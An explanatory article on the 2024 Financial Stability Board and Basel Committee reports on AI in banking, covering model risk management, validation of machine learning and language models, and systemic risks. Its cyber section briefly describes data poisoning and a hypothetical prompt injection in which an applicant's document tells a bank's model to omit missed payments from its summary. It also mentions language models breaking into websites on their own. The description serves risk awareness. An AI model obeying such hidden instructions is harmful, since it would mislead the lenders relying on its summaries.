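# AI in banking: the 2024 reports of the Financial Stability Board and the Basel Committee, and what supervisors did next

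## What model risk is, and who writes the rules for banks

In 2024 two international bodies, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), published reports that cover artificial intelligence (AI) in finance. Neither report is binding on banks. A bank's national supervisor, the public authority that oversees its safety and can require it to act, decides what the bank must do.

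The Basel Committee's *Digitalisation of finance* (May 2024) covers AI as one of four technologies. The Financial Stability Board's *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (November 2024) is entirely about AI. Both bodies had done earlier work in this area. In 2017 the FSB catalogued the uses of AI in finance, from credit scoring to trading, and the supply and demand factors behind them. In 2018 the Basel Committee outlined five scenarios for how financial technology might change banks, ranging from a modernised version of the existing bank to one that customers bypass altogether.

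### Two bodies without legal force

The FSB promotes international financial stability and reports on its work to the G20 governments. Its decision-making body, the Plenary, has 59 representatives from 25 jurisdictions and 14 more from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Organisational Structure and Governance*. The national seats belong to finance ministries, central banks and supervisors. The FSB is an association under the Swiss Civil Code, with its seat in Basel. It decides by consensus, and under its Articles of Association its policy work creates no legal rights or obligations (Financial Stability Board, 2025). A member can withdraw from any piece of that work that conflicts with its own legal or policy framework.

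The Basel Committee has a narrower remit than the Financial Stability Board and sets standards for the regulation of banks. Its *Organisation and governance* lists 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, all central banks or bank supervisors. Under its *Charter*, the Committee has no supranational authority and its decisions "do not have legal force". It relies on its members' promise to put agreed standards into domestic law by a set date, so a Basel standard applies to a bank only after a national authority has written it into a national rule.

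That promise covers only standards. Under the Charter, guidelines elaborate on the standards, while sound practices describe what supervisors and banks already do, and members need only compare these with their own practices. *Digitalisation of finance* has less authority than any of these, because the Basel Committee stated that the report's conclusions are not formal standards or guidance.

The FSB and the Basel Committee share many members. The Federal Reserve, Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the Reserve Bank of India sit on both bodies, and the Basel Committee is a member of the FSB. So when a national rule resembles a passage in one of the reports, it is hard to tell whether the supervisor followed the report or brought the practice to Basel in the first place.

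The Financial Stability Institute, in the same city, is often confused with these two bodies. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks and hosts both bodies' secretariats, runs the institute jointly with the Basel Committee. The institute dates from 1998, and its mandate is to assist supervisors worldwide (Financial Stability Institute, *About the FSI*). Its papers express only their authors' views. *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024), which surveys AI rules for banks and insurers, carries a notice to that effect. Its findings are therefore evidence about supervision, not a position of the BIS or the Basel Committee.

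### Model risk

Banks used statistical formulas to decide on loans long before generative AI, and supervisors already had the term "model risk" for the risk of loss or bad decisions because a model is wrong or because people use it wrongly. The starting point is the US *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers know by its letter number, SR 11-7. It was issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) has since replaced it, but the 2011 text was current when both international reports appeared in 2024, and the Financial Stability Board cites it in its discussion of model risk.

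In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs can be partly or wholly expert opinion, but the output has to be a number, which few people saw as a problem at the time.

They traced model risk to two causes. A model may contain an error, which can enter at any stage from the choice of theory to the computer code. Or a sound model may be used where it doesn't fit, because the bank deliberately applies it to a new product or keeps using it while its customers change. The risk grows with complexity, uncertainty about the inputs and breadth of use, and several models can fail together if they rest on the same data or assumptions. How strict the controls should be depends on materiality, meaning how much harm a failure could do to the bank or its customers.

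All the controls rest on a principle that the agencies called "effective challenge": critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. These people need the right incentives, competence and influence. For example, a reviewer lacks the right incentives if their bonus depends on the model's launch, and lacks influence if nobody reads their memos.

### One credit score, from development to outcomes

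Suppose a bank wants to score applications for personal loans. The figures in this example are invented, but the steps come from the 2011 guidance.

**Development.** The developers write down what the score is for, in this case to estimate the chance that a new borrower defaults within twelve months. They collect past loans, check that those borrowers resemble the ones the bank now expects, and fit a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability:

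z = −3 + 2 × (debt ÷ annual income) + 0.8 × (missed payments) − 0.05 × (years in job)

probability of default = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

An applicant who owes half a year's income, has missed one payment and has spent four years in the same job gets z = −1.4, which means a default probability of about 20 per cent. Without the missed payment, z is −2.2 and the probability is about 10 per cent, so anyone can see that the missed payment roughly doubles it. The developers document all this well enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to follow it.

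**Independent validation.** The bank then has the score tested by staff who did not build it, will not use it and gain nothing if it passes. They review the theory and the data, and run a sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs slightly and then to extremes to check whether the output moves as it should. A validator would notice here that forty years in one job cancels two and a half missed payments, and would ask how many such people were in the data.

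**Approval.** If the validators find serious faults, the bank should not use the model, or should allow only tightly limited use, until the developers have fixed the faults. Once the model is approved, the bank records it in its model inventory, along with its purpose, any restrictions on its use, the names of the people responsible and the date of the next validation.

**Monitoring.** From the first day of use, staff check that the incoming data remain accurate and that nobody has altered the code without authority. They compare the score with a benchmark, such as a credit bureau's data. They also track overrides, when a loan officer sets the score aside. Frequent overrides, or overrides that regularly turn out better than the model, suggest that it needs rebuilding. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks to review every model at least once a year.

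The final step is **outcomes analysis**, in which the bank compares the model's estimates with what happened. If the model gives 1,000 borrowers a 10 per cent chance of default, about 100 should default. If defaults were independent of one another, the standard deviation would be about 9.5, so chance could not plausibly explain 160 defaults. But defaults cluster in a recession, so the bank has to work out how much of the gap is due to the model and how much to the economy. It should also check the ranking separately, because a model can understate everybody's risk and still put borrowers in the right order. Such a model is good enough for choosing whom to refuse, but not for setting interest rates.

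Back-testing, the strictest form of this comparison, covers a period that was not used to develop the model. It is slow, because a forecast of default within twelve months cannot be fully checked until those twelve months have passed. The agencies therefore also asked for early-warning measures to use in the meantime.

### When the score comes from machine learning

Machine learning replaces the formula with a rule that an algorithm derives from data. The Basel Committee reported that some Italian lenders already approve and monitor loans to households and companies with random forests and similar methods, which combine the results of many decision trees. The appeal of these methods is their accuracy, since trees can pick up patterns that the formula above cannot express, for instance that time in a job matters only for applicants with heavy debts.

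In development, the data now determines much of a model's design. A person chose the three inputs in the formula and could defend each weight. A forest learns its rule from the data, so a flaw in the data becomes a flaw in the rule. The Financial Stability Board therefore expects data problems to matter more with AI. One such problem is discrimination. Only half of the Italian lenders had fairness standards, and these removed variables such as gender and age but left in any others that act as proxies for them.

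Validation suffers most, because a model made of 500 trees has no weights to read, and a validator could inspect every branch without learning why one applicant scored badly. Sensitivity analysis still works in principle, but twenty inputs with ten possible values each allow 10^20 combinations, so the validator can only test a sample. Crisanto and colleagues attribute the extra model risk to a lack of explainability, the degree to which people can understand how inputs become outputs. Without it, they argue, it is hard to judge whether a model is appropriate at all. The Financial Stability Board also warned that complexity and opacity make it difficult to find validators who are both independent and knowledgeable, as effective challenge requires. Lenders in Italy are developing post hoc explainers, separate tools that estimate after the fact why a model gave an output, but these also have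 limits.

Approval tends to come with a condition. In the Italian cases, a credit analyst must make the final decision (a "human in the loop"). Some lenders plan to remove the analyst from fast lending after a test period. By the reasoning of the 2011 guidance, that would be a new use of an existing model, so the model would need to be validated again even if it had not changed.

Monitoring can still show that something is wrong, but finding the cause takes longer. The Financial Stability Board was most worried about this happening in a crisis, when large errors are more likely and time is short. Overrides probably also give the bank less information, since an analyst who cannot see why a score is low will struggle to explain what is wrong with it.

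Outcomes analysis works almost as well for a forest as for a formula. Both produce a probability, and the borrower still repays or defaults, so 160 defaults against an expected 100 are equally strong evidence against either model. But a validator could have caught the formula's odd treatment of forty-year careers before the bank lent anything, whereas a similar oddity in a forest may show up only in the losses.

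### When the model is a language model from outside

Credit scoring, whether by a formula or a random forest, is traditional AI, which finds patterns in past data to classify or predict. Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content, usually from a foundation model, a large pre-trained model that many firms adapt to their own uses. A large language model is a generative model that produces text. It breaks a passage into small units, represents them as numbers, weighs how they relate to each other, calculates which word is likely to come next, adds a word and repeats. The Financial Stability Board describes the output as the result of a stochastic process, meaning one that involves chance.

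Few banks train such a model, because of the cost. Most banks get access to one directly from its developer, rent it through a cloud company, or download it from an open repository. A bank might, for example, buy access to a model that summarises applicants' files for its credit officers.

The 2011 guidance also covered models bought from vendors. The Federal Reserve and OCC expected the vendor to supply evidence of how it had built the model and where the model fails. The bank was to find out what data had gone into the model and judge whether they suited its own customers. If the code was secret, the bank could rely more on sensitivity analysis, benchmarking and its own record of outcomes. Nearly all of these expectations are harder to meet with a language model.

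The first difficulty is the data, because the training sources for pre-trained models are often opaque or unavailable. The Financial Stability Board noted that this holds even for many models whose developers call them open source. Back-testing is also harder, because it requires data from a period outside the development data. A bank that tests a model on company accounts from 2022 cannot rule out that the training text included those accounts and news of which companies later failed. Only private files or documents newer than the model avoid this problem. Benchmarking against a rival product is also less reliable than it appears, because many of these models share an architecture and are trained on the same web pages, so two of them can agree by making the same mistake. The Federal Reserve and OCC had already cautioned that a close match with a benchmark can give false comfort.

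Under the 2011 definition, a model produces quantitative estimates. On a strict reading, a language model therefore falls outside the definition when it writes a summary, but inside it when a bank asks it for a score from 1 to 100. The agencies added in a footnote that qualitative methods outside the definition also need rigorous control, but did not explain what that meant.

Free text also complicates outcomes analysis. A bank can check a default prediction against whether the borrower defaulted, but a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the one fact that mattered. The bank has to write a marking scheme and pay people to apply it. If reviewers check 400 summaries and find a false statement in 12, the error rate is 3 per cent, but sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 5 per cent. That range assumes the reviewers caught every error,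 and language models' hallucinations, which are confident statements that are false, can be hard to spot. The Financial Stability Board considered error rates for text harder to produce, "though not impossible".

Another difference is that the formula gives the same applicant 20 per cent every time, while a language model may summarise the same file differently from one day to the next. Sensitivity analysis treats a large change in output after a small change in input as a sign of instability, but a language model's output can change even when the input stays the same. A validator therefore has to run each test case many times and judge how much the results vary. Some providers let customers reduce the variation, for example by always taking the most likely next word, though this does not always remove it. The bank should also store each summary that a credit officer relied on, because it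 may be unable to produce the same one again.

Updates are the last problem, and the one that fits the 2011 guidance worst. The Federal Reserve and OCC expected banks to let only approved people change a model's code, log each change, and validate material changes before they took effect. But a provider that runs the model on its own servers can change it without the bank's involvement, and the bank may notice only because the summaries read differently. Its validation file then describes a version no longer in use. A bank that downloads an open model to its own machines avoids this because it controls any changes, though the training data remain just as obscure. A bank that uses a provider's servers needs a contract that requires advance notice of updates. It also needs a fixed set of test files to rerun at regular intervals, in case the provider fails to give notice.

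## The Basel Committee's 2024 report on digitalisation

Almost every step of the 2011 guidance is hard to apply to a language model from an outside supplier, and in early 2024 banks were still working out how to do it. *Digitalisation of finance* describes some of what they tried. It covers AI alongside application programming interfaces, which let two programs exchange data (such as a budgeting app reading a customer's bank balance), distributed ledgers, which keep one shared record across many computers, and cloud computing. The part that introduces AI fills a little over two of the report's 37 pages. Later passages on risk and on model risk management also discuss AI, but the report gives a good deal of space to stablecoins and open banking too. On the report's web page, the Basel Committee (2024) lists its topics as operational risk, supervisory cooperation and fintech.

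Most of the report's evidence comes from supervisors. The Basel Committee surveyed its members and those of the Basel Consultative Group, a forum that includes supervisors from non-member countries. It also drew on research and on discussions with people outside supervision. The phrase "some banks" therefore usually means that one or more supervisors reported a practice, and the Committee seldom gives a count. It included case studies for information and endorsed none of the practices in them. It said twice that the implications it draws are not formal standards or guidance.

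### What banks were doing with AI

Banks already used AI in credit decisions, trading, pricing, capital planning, fraud detection, chatbots and marketing, but the Basel Committee judged that most were cautious. In higher-risk uses, they often did not let AI make the final decision. Some used an AI model only as a benchmark for the main model, and others gave its output to a person who then decided. Some banks said they were cautious partly because they did not know what supervisors would expect on accountability, privacy, fairness and explainability. Banks were even more cautious with generative AI, which they mostly tried out on internal tasks to save staff time.

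Checks for money laundering are a good example of the usual arrangement. A bank's monitoring system raises many alerts, and staff have to clear them all, though many are false. In January 2023 the Japanese Bankers Association set up an agency that uses AI to score how risky alerts are. Banks send their alerts to the agency's database and get scores back, but each bank must still review the scores and decide what to do. The Monetary Authority of Singapore judges such models mainly by whether people can explain their outputs and whether they work better than conventional methods.

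The Committee treated model risk as a kind of operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. It therefore listed model risk with cyber attacks, fraud and legal uncertainty. One danger it named is overfitting, where a model follows its training data so closely that it fails on new cases. Another is that a model may update itself as new data arrive, and a validator may struggle to find where it has changed.

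### Controls that depend on the model

According to the Basel Committee, a bank's model risk management may take account of a model's impact (its materiality), its complexity and how the bank uses it. Use can matter as much as the model itself. An error in a random forest that estimates defaults wastes some staff time if the bank uses the forest only as a benchmark for its main scorecard, but it costs money and harms applicants if the forest approves loans. The Committee found that banks generally apply more human oversight to more material uses.

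It did not explain how to combine these factors when they point in different directions. For example, a simple formula that sets interest rates for a million customers has a large impact but almost no complexity, while a language model that drafts minutes of internal meetings is complex but has little impact. The 2011 guidance was based on materiality, so the interest-rate formula would have come first. The survey shows that some banks had begun to give complexity more weight for generative AI.

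The Committee also set no single required level of explainability. It wrote that the appropriate level and type may vary with the use and the user, which is sensible but leaves much of the decision to the bank. A validator needs to know how the model behaves across all applicants, including unusual ones. A credit analyst wants the reason for one low score, and an applicant wants to know what to do about it. One explanation will rarely serve all three. For an alert that a clerk will check anyway, a rough indication of what looked suspicious may be enough.

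Some banks use post hoc explainers, which estimate how a model reached its output, and the Committee asked that banks understand the limits of these tools too. An explainer's estimate can be wrong even when the model is right, so a bank that relies on one has, in effect, a second model to validate. The Committee did not say this, nor did it describe the tools' limits. It reported that some banks had set up executive committees to oversee the ethics, fairness, performance and explainability of their AI.

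### Controls on generative AI

The Basel Committee thought that the tools banks use to explain traditional AI might not suit generative models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). This probably explains why nearly all the controls that supervisors described in the survey act outside the model, by restricting who uses it, what goes in and what comes out. The Committee listed these controls in a table of "potential" mitigants, but did not record how many banks had adopted each one or how well it worked.

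The bank in the earlier example would first need internal approval to use a language model to summarise applicants' files. Some banks had a firm-wide AI policy or a manual on responsible use. Some required formal approval, for instance from both the IT department and the model risk function, and some had dedicated committees to assess each proposed use. Banks also divided responsibility among the model's owner, developers, users and validators. This is close to what the 2011 guidance expected, except for the IT department's role in approval.

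The bank might then limit the use. One rule in the table allows generative AI only for low-risk activities that involve no strategy or decisions. The file summary is hard to classify under this rule, because the model makes no decision, but the officer who does may read little besides the summary. Other banks allowed only applications installed on their own machines, blocked public tools such as ChatGPT, or kept sensitive data out of prompts. Local installation strongly protects customers' data, but it excludes any model that a provider runs only on its own servers.

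**Vetted libraries.** Some banks tied the model to a library of documents that they had checked. The technique, retrieval-augmented generation, has a few steps:

1. The bank collects approved documents, such as its lending manual and the applicant's own papers.
2. When an officer asks a question, a search program finds the passages in the library that seem most relevant.
3. The program adds those passages to the question and sends both to the model.
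4. The model writes an answer from them, ideally with a reference to each passage.

Banks then check whether the source, or the content attributed to it, exists. This catches invented documents but is less good at catching real ones that the model has misread. It cannot catch omissions, because a missing fact has no reference to check. The search can also miss the right passage, and the model then answers from the wrong one.

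**Tracing of sources.** Under another entry in the table, banks would adopt only models that can trace the original sources of the text they generate. Read strictly, this would rule out most foundation models, because a model's parameters do not record which training documents led to a given sentence. A system that retrieves passages from a vetted library can at least list them, and the supervisors may have meant only that.

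Some banks demanded more validation of generative AI "even for lower risk use cases". This departs from the principle that materiality decides how strict the controls are. There is a reasonable case for it, since one foundation model may serve dozens of small uses in the same bank, and a fault that hardly matters in any one of them could matter in total. But a bank may then spend its few validators on meeting notes while an old pricing formula waits for review. The table also lists tests and security reviews before launch, detailed studies of how a prompt's wording affects the output, extensive user tests and continued monitoring after launch. Banks that train a model further on their own data also check the quality of that data.

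**Human review.** In the last group of controls, staff review the outputs, and the banks teach them which errors to look for. Training helps them spot a summary that contradicts itself or gives an implausible income. To find an omission, though, the credit officer has to open the original file, and an officer who does that for every applicant gets little benefit from the summary.

For models from outside firms, some banks added security scans and contracts that restrict the use of personal data. Some had also developed ways to question a vendor's model and probe it for weaknesses and bias, which partly provides the independent testing that the 2011 guidance expected for vendor products.

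The Committee warned that many of these practices were still evolving, and that nobody had yet seen how well many of them worked "through different phases of the business cycle or periods of stress". The warning opens the chapter on risk management, so it applies to cloud contracts and ledger projects as much as to AI. It is particularly relevant to AI models trained on a few good years, because the link between a borrower's circumstances and default can change in a recession. Human review may weaken at the same time. If analysts check 200 flagged loans a day at five minutes each, the work takes nearly 17 hours of staff time. If a recession triples the flags, the same care takes 50 hours, and analysts will probably check each loan less carefully.

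In *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending*, Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi studied how AI interacts with relationship lending, in which a bank relies on its long acquaintance with a borrower. They matched Italian banks' investments in AI credit scoring with records of loans from the year before and the year after the outbreak of Covid-19. They did not test whether validation or human review caught errors. The pandemic was also an unusual crisis for lenders, because state guarantees and payment holidays held down defaults.

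### Credit scoring in Italy

The Basel Committee's fullest account of AI in lending is a case study of banks and non-bank lenders in Italy. Bonaccorsi Di Patti, Calabresi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in credit scoring*, had already surveyed Italian lenders about their use of AI and their awareness of its risks.

Their models are all built from decision trees. A single tree sorts applicants with a series of questions, such as whether debt exceeds half of income. A random forest grows each of its trees on a different random portion of the data. XGBoost, the third method the Committee named, grows its trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The Committee reported that these models strike a good balance between accuracy and explainability. That claim is easier to accept for one small tree, which a person can read from top to bottom, than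 for several hundred boosted trees. Most lenders developed their models in-house with outside support, and a few outsourced them completely.

In two cases the models were also used in calculating risk-weighted assets, a measure of a bank's lending that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones and determines how much capital the bank must hold. A bank that uses its own models for this enters its estimate of each borrower's default probability into a formula set by the Basel rules, and a lower estimate generally means a lower capital requirement. If the model understates defaults, the bank makes loans it should have refused and holds too little capital against them, and both problems emerge in the same recession.

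Elsewhere the models mainly support the credit analyst, who makes the final decision on new loans and on warnings about existing borrowers. The Committee did not say how long the test period would last before some lenders stop using an analyst for fast loans. Defaults take time to appear, so a short trial in a calm year would be weak evidence for removing the analyst.

The lenders were also developing two kinds of explainers to identify which variables lay behind a refusal or a warning. Feature importance ranks the variables by how much they affect the model's results. Shapley values divide one applicant's score among the variables, which can show, for example, that a missed payment lowered the score more than anything else. Lenders shared these findings with senior managers and business units but not with customers. An applicant whose missed payment was recorded by mistake would therefore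 not learn that it had counted against them, and would not know to point out the error. The Committee noted elsewhere in the report that some jurisdictions require lenders to identify the specific factors behind a refusal. The Italian practice would not meet that requirement.

The lenders had done least on fairness. The Committee reported that only half had a standard, but did not say how many lenders it counted. They deleted gender and age from the data, a method the Committee called "fairness through unawareness". This method leaves in other variables that act as proxies for gender and age.

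A lending model can refuse more women than men even if it has no data on gender. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and 10 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women work part-time. A model that refuses all part-time workers would turn away 100 men and 400 women. Part-time workers may really default more often, in which case the law determines whether the lender may refuse them. But the model may have learned the link from years when loan officers were quicker to declare a woman's loan in default, and it would then repeat that bias in new decisions. Removing gender from the data also makes the bias harder to detect, because the bank cannot compare refusal rates for men and women.

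The lenders expected better predictions and lower costs. They also hoped to reach new markets, because the models might predict defaults even for kinds of borrower missing from the data. This is doubtful, because the 2011 guidance lists using a model on customers unlike those it was built on as one of the two basic causes of model risk, and tree methods also have no data on such borrowers. The case study ranks operational risk as the main danger of these models and treats legal and reputational risk as less material, which is apparently the lenders' own view. This ranking is hard to reconcile with the Committee's warning, later in the same document, that opaque models could produce discriminatory results and lead to bad publicity and penalties.

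### Eight implications, none of them headed AI

The Basel Committee closed with eight implications for banks and supervisors. In shortened form, they concern:

1. the changing nature of banking risks, and their effect on traditional financial risks;
2. safety and soundness when banks adopt new technologies and business models;
3. the blurring line between banks and other firms that offer banking services;
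4. data as a critical resource;
5. the use of service providers;
6. human judgment in risk management and supervision;
7. resources, staff and capabilities;
8. communication and cooperation among authorities.

None has AI or model risk in its heading. This is partly because of the report's scope and partly because many authorities, as they told the Committee, apply the same general rules whatever the technology. Only a few, including those in Hong Kong and Singapore, had issued principles specifically on AI. The rest relied on existing guidance in areas such as model risk, cyber security and outsourcing, and most thought this would be enough for generative AI too. The Committee's findings give some reason to doubt that, since banks had already found that they needed extra validation for low-risk uses and that their usual methods of explaining models might not be suitable.

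**Service providers.** The Committee uses this term for outside suppliers, other companies in the bank's own group and firms further down the supply chain. It advised banks to compare their controls over a supplier's work with the standard they apply to their own operations. For AI, that would mean testing a vendor's credit-scoring model about as rigorously as one built in-house, allowing for the risk involved. No single bank can see how many of its competitors use the same provider. The Committee was unusually direct in writing that supervisors should assess the systemic risk from this concentration. In November 2025 the Basel Committee (2025) approved final principles on managing third-party risk.

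The Basel Committee said that ultimate responsibility for risk management stays with a bank's board and senior management, even when a model makes the decision. It said that a human in the loop "can be" an important safeguard but did not require one, so the Italian plan to remove the analyst from fast loans does not conflict with the report. Supervisors also increasingly use AI, for instance to summarise documents or check banks' credit risk estimates. The Committee wanted these tools to support supervisors' judgment, not replace it, and said they should not make supervisors less willing to act against unsafe practices.

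**Staff skills.** Banks and supervisors both need people who understand the technology, and the Committee suggested that both review their staffing and training, hire specialists and join forums with industry. In the survey, supervisors admitted to a lack of specialist knowledge, which the pace of change made worse. Some had responded with training programmes and internal networks of experts, and one had founded a digital finance academy. Banks that cannot build a foundation model must buy one, and they may then lack the skills to judge it. Effective challenge needs competent reviewers, so the fifth implication depends on the seventh.

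The Committee promised to keep watching developments and to consider further standards or guidance where necessary. By 2026 its attention had turned to security. In May its members noted that the most advanced AI models could help banks find weaknesses in their systems, but that malicious use could change the speed and scale of attacks, and the Committee again undertook to monitor the matter. It took a more concrete step at a meeting in Indonesia on 28 and 29 September 2026, when it decided to review whether its categories of operational risk losses are adequate, with particular attention to cyber security and AI, according to Alves (2026), in *Comité de Basileia reforça vigilância sobre inteligência artificial e risco das criptomoedas*. At present a bank might record compensation for a chatbot's bad advice under business practices and an AI outage under system failures, which would make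 it difficult for a supervisor to add up the losses from AI.

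## The Financial Stability Board's 2024 report on AI

The Financial Stability Board published its report on 14 November 2024. The Board examined whether many firms' separate decisions to use AI could together make the financial system more fragile, even if each decision is sensible on its own, whereas the Basel Committee wrote mainly about risks inside banks. The Board drew on its members' experience, published research and meetings with industry, including a round table held jointly with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

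### What counts as a vulnerability

The FSB organised its findings around the term "vulnerability", which comes from the surveillance framework it uses to look for weaknesses in the financial system (FSB, 2021). A vulnerability is a property of the system that reflects a build-up of imbalances, may make a shock more likely, and may turn a shock into a wider disruption. For example, if forty banks run their fraud checks on one cloud company's servers, their shared dependence is a vulnerability even while the servers are working. A server failure would be a shock.

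The framework is forward-looking, so the FSB can list a danger that has not yet caused losses. Under the framework, a disruption threatens financial stability only if it is severe enough to damage the real economy. A chatbot that misleads a few thousand customers would harm them and their bank but would not meet that test.

The Financial Stability Board identified four main vulnerabilities: dependence on suppliers, correlated markets, cyber attacks, and model risk together with data quality and governance. None is unique to AI, but the FSB argues that AI could make them worse because firms use it more widely, rely on specialised chips and cloud services to run it, and adopt models whose training data they cannot inspect.

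### The missing evidence on adoption

How much this matters depends on how many firms use AI and for what, and the FSB acknowledged that it had little data on either. It cited two surveys of British financial firms, in which the share of respondents using machine learning rose from 67 per cent in 2019 to 72 per cent in 2022. But 63 per cent of the firms approached in 2019 and 58 per cent of those approached in 2022 did not reply. If none of the firms that did not reply in 2019 used machine learning, the true share that year was about 25 per cent, and if all of them did, it was about 88 per cent. The range for 2022 is nearly as wide, so the five-point rise is weak evidence of a change across the industry. The FSB also warned that the sample leaned towards larger firms.

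A US Census Bureau survey of the whole economy gave a much lower figure. In June 2024, 4.7 per cent of firms used any of five AI-related technologies to produce goods or services. The share in finance was higher but still below 6.7 per cent. The surveys may not conflict, because a bank that uses AI to check for fraud might not count that as producing a service. The FSB suggested another reason for the gap, that firms feel pressure to be seen to adopt AI.

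Lenders, insurers and asset managers had already put AI into credit decisions, claims and portfolios, but the FSB could not tell whether it was central to that work, and a reliable count of users would not have settled the question. National authorities mostly had irregular snapshots of narrow groups of institutions, and they knew even less about lightly regulated or unregulated firms. Many also lacked the staff to interpret better data. In a survey of 64 financial regulators, most respondents reported a shortage of data science and essential IT skills. Oezcan (2025), a member of the FSB's secretariat, later summarised the 2024 finding on adoption as "not yet transformational".

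### Dependence on chips, cloud services and models

A bank that uses AI can depend on outside firms at several levels. It buys accelerated computing chips, which perform many calculations at once, or rents them from a cloud company. Cloud companies also supply tools for building AI applications and, increasingly, access to the models themselves. A bank that wants a language model generally adapts one that a technology company has trained. It may also depend on a cloud company with which it has no contract, for example if its fraud software vendor uses that company's servers.

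The Financial Stability Board (FSB) describes two forms of provider concentration. Many firms may rely on a few providers for one service, or a firm may rely on one provider for several services. Both can occur together because some technology companies sell combinations of hardware, software, cloud services and models. In 2024 the FSB judged model training to be the most competitive part of the AI supply chain and chips the most concentrated, with dominant firms in both design and manufacture. Financial data was also becoming more concentrated as large vendors, whose data feed many firms' predictive models, bought smaller ones. The FSB thought some concentration was hard to avoid because AI services tend to have increasing returns to scale, which give large providers a cost advantage.

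It then listed what could change concentration in the market for language models:

| Could raise concentration | Could lower concentration |
|---|---|
| The cost of training a model, and of switching to another one | Better open models that anyone can download |
| A shortage of chips, which favours companies that already have them | Model designs that need less computing power |
| Large technology firms' investments in leading AI laboratories | More competition among chip makers |
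| Companies that operate at several levels of the supply chain | Demand for models specialised in one task or field |
| Demand for general models that also handle images and sound | |

Open models made up 66 per cent of new foundation models in 2023, up from 33 per cent in 2021. But those figures count releases, not use, and a bank that replaces a closed model with an open one may still run it on the same cloud. At the OECD round table, someone from a large financial institution described running small language models on the institution's own chips. An institution that does this no longer depends on a cloud company for those models, but it still depends on the chip maker.

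Concentration endangers the whole system only if a service is widely used, critical to the firms that use it, and hard to replace. The FSB's 2023 toolkit defines a service as critical if its failure could significantly impair a firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. Suppose two banks use the same language model, one to draft minutes and the other to screen payments. During an outage, the first loses some staff time, while the second must either hold payments back or let them through unchecked. The second bank would be fairly safe if it could switch models within the hour, but it has written its instructions and tests for one model and validated only that one, so switching will probably take much longer.

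The FSB was also concerned about tools that write computer code. If engineers at many firms use the same few tools to maintain payment and core banking software, a fault in one tool could enter many systems at once. A bank could overlook this dependence because the tool is not running when a payment goes through. But the FSB accepted that a close relationship with one provider can sometimes improve risk management and resilience. A small bank's own servers are not necessarily safer than a large cloud company's.

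### Markets that move together

Firms that share suppliers may also make the same decisions at the same time. The Financial Stability Board gave four reasons why firms might end up with similar models and data:

1. **Herding.** Firms copy the data and models that others have chosen.
2. **Network effects.** A supplier's model may improve as more people use it, which attracts still more users.
3. **Limited choice.** Few models and data sources may be good enough.
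4. **Lack of transparency.** Suppliers may not disclose their training data, so firms can share a source without knowing it.

A firm can choose to stop copying its competitors, but it cannot diversify away from a data source it does not know it has.

An invented example shows why correlated errors matter. Suppose ten banks each misjudge their annual loan losses by a typical £1 million (one standard deviation). If their errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the typical error for all ten together is £√10 million, or about £3.2 million. If each pair of banks has a correlation of 0.5, it is £√55 million, or about £7.4 million. If all ten make exactly the same error, it is £10 million. A supervisor who examines the banks one at a time would not notice the difference, because each bank's typical error is the same in all three cases. In the extreme case, the FSB said, a shock could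 affect that part of the financial sector "as if it were a single institution".

In trading, similar models may all sell when they detect the same signal, and the falling price may cause others to sell. The FSB thought this could make markets more volatile, drain liquidity in a downturn and raise the chance of a flash crash, a sudden, very steep fall in prices. In lending, models built to similar risk standards may lead banks to cut credit together just as the economy weakens.

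Automation could speed all this up, since companies increasingly have semi-automated cash management tools that might move deposits out of a bank within moments of bad news. A firm can turn off a misbehaving automated system with a "kill switch", but if many firms do so at once, the loss of trading could make the stress worse.

The FSB said the effect of language models on markets depends on how firms use them. The effect should be minimal if firms mostly use them to draft documents and look up information. It could be large if the models shape investment strategies and risk management, because most of them share an architecture and many share training data. AI-written text on the internet could make later models even more similar if developers train on it. The FSB also said AI might make markets more diverse by helping firms build customised strategies.

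To limit the damage from AI-driven market correlations, the FSB pointed to disclosure rules and to circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. It also wanted better monitoring, because correlation only becomes visible when someone compares many firms. Much of this argument rests on reasoning about how markets would behave. A year later, authorities still had little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations affect market outcomes, according to the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025).

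### Cyber attacks

Generative AI can help attackers write malicious software, impersonate people and invent identities, and it lowers the skill they need. The Financial Stability Board also cited research in which language models broke into websites on their own. A bank's AI systems are also new targets. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data that a model learns from. In prompt injection, the attacker manipulates a model through its input, usually to extract confidential information. A loan applicant might also use prompt injection by hiding an instruction in a document that tells the bank's model to leave missed payments out of its summary.

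Most cyber attacks harm only the firm they hit. An attack threatens financial stability if it disables a payment system, a central bank, a very large firm or a supplier that others cannot quickly replace, or if it frightens people into withdrawing their money. AI also helps defenders, for instance by detecting unusual activity and speeding up the response, and most respondents in a survey of central banks' cyber security experts thought generative AI would bring more benefits than risks. The FSB was less optimistic about the short run because banks were adopting the technology cautiously and criminals had no reason to do the same. By August 2026 its chair, Andrew Bailey, was telling G20 ministers that AI's effect on cyber risk was the most immediate concern for the global financial system, as Seers reported for Reuters.

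### Model risk, data quality and governance

The Financial Stability Board spent a little over a page on model risk. It argued that wider use of AI could raise this risk to the extent that models are harder to validate, monitor and correct, and that firms without strong governance are the most exposed. It did not estimate the size of the effect, and it explained most of its reasons in only a sentence or two.

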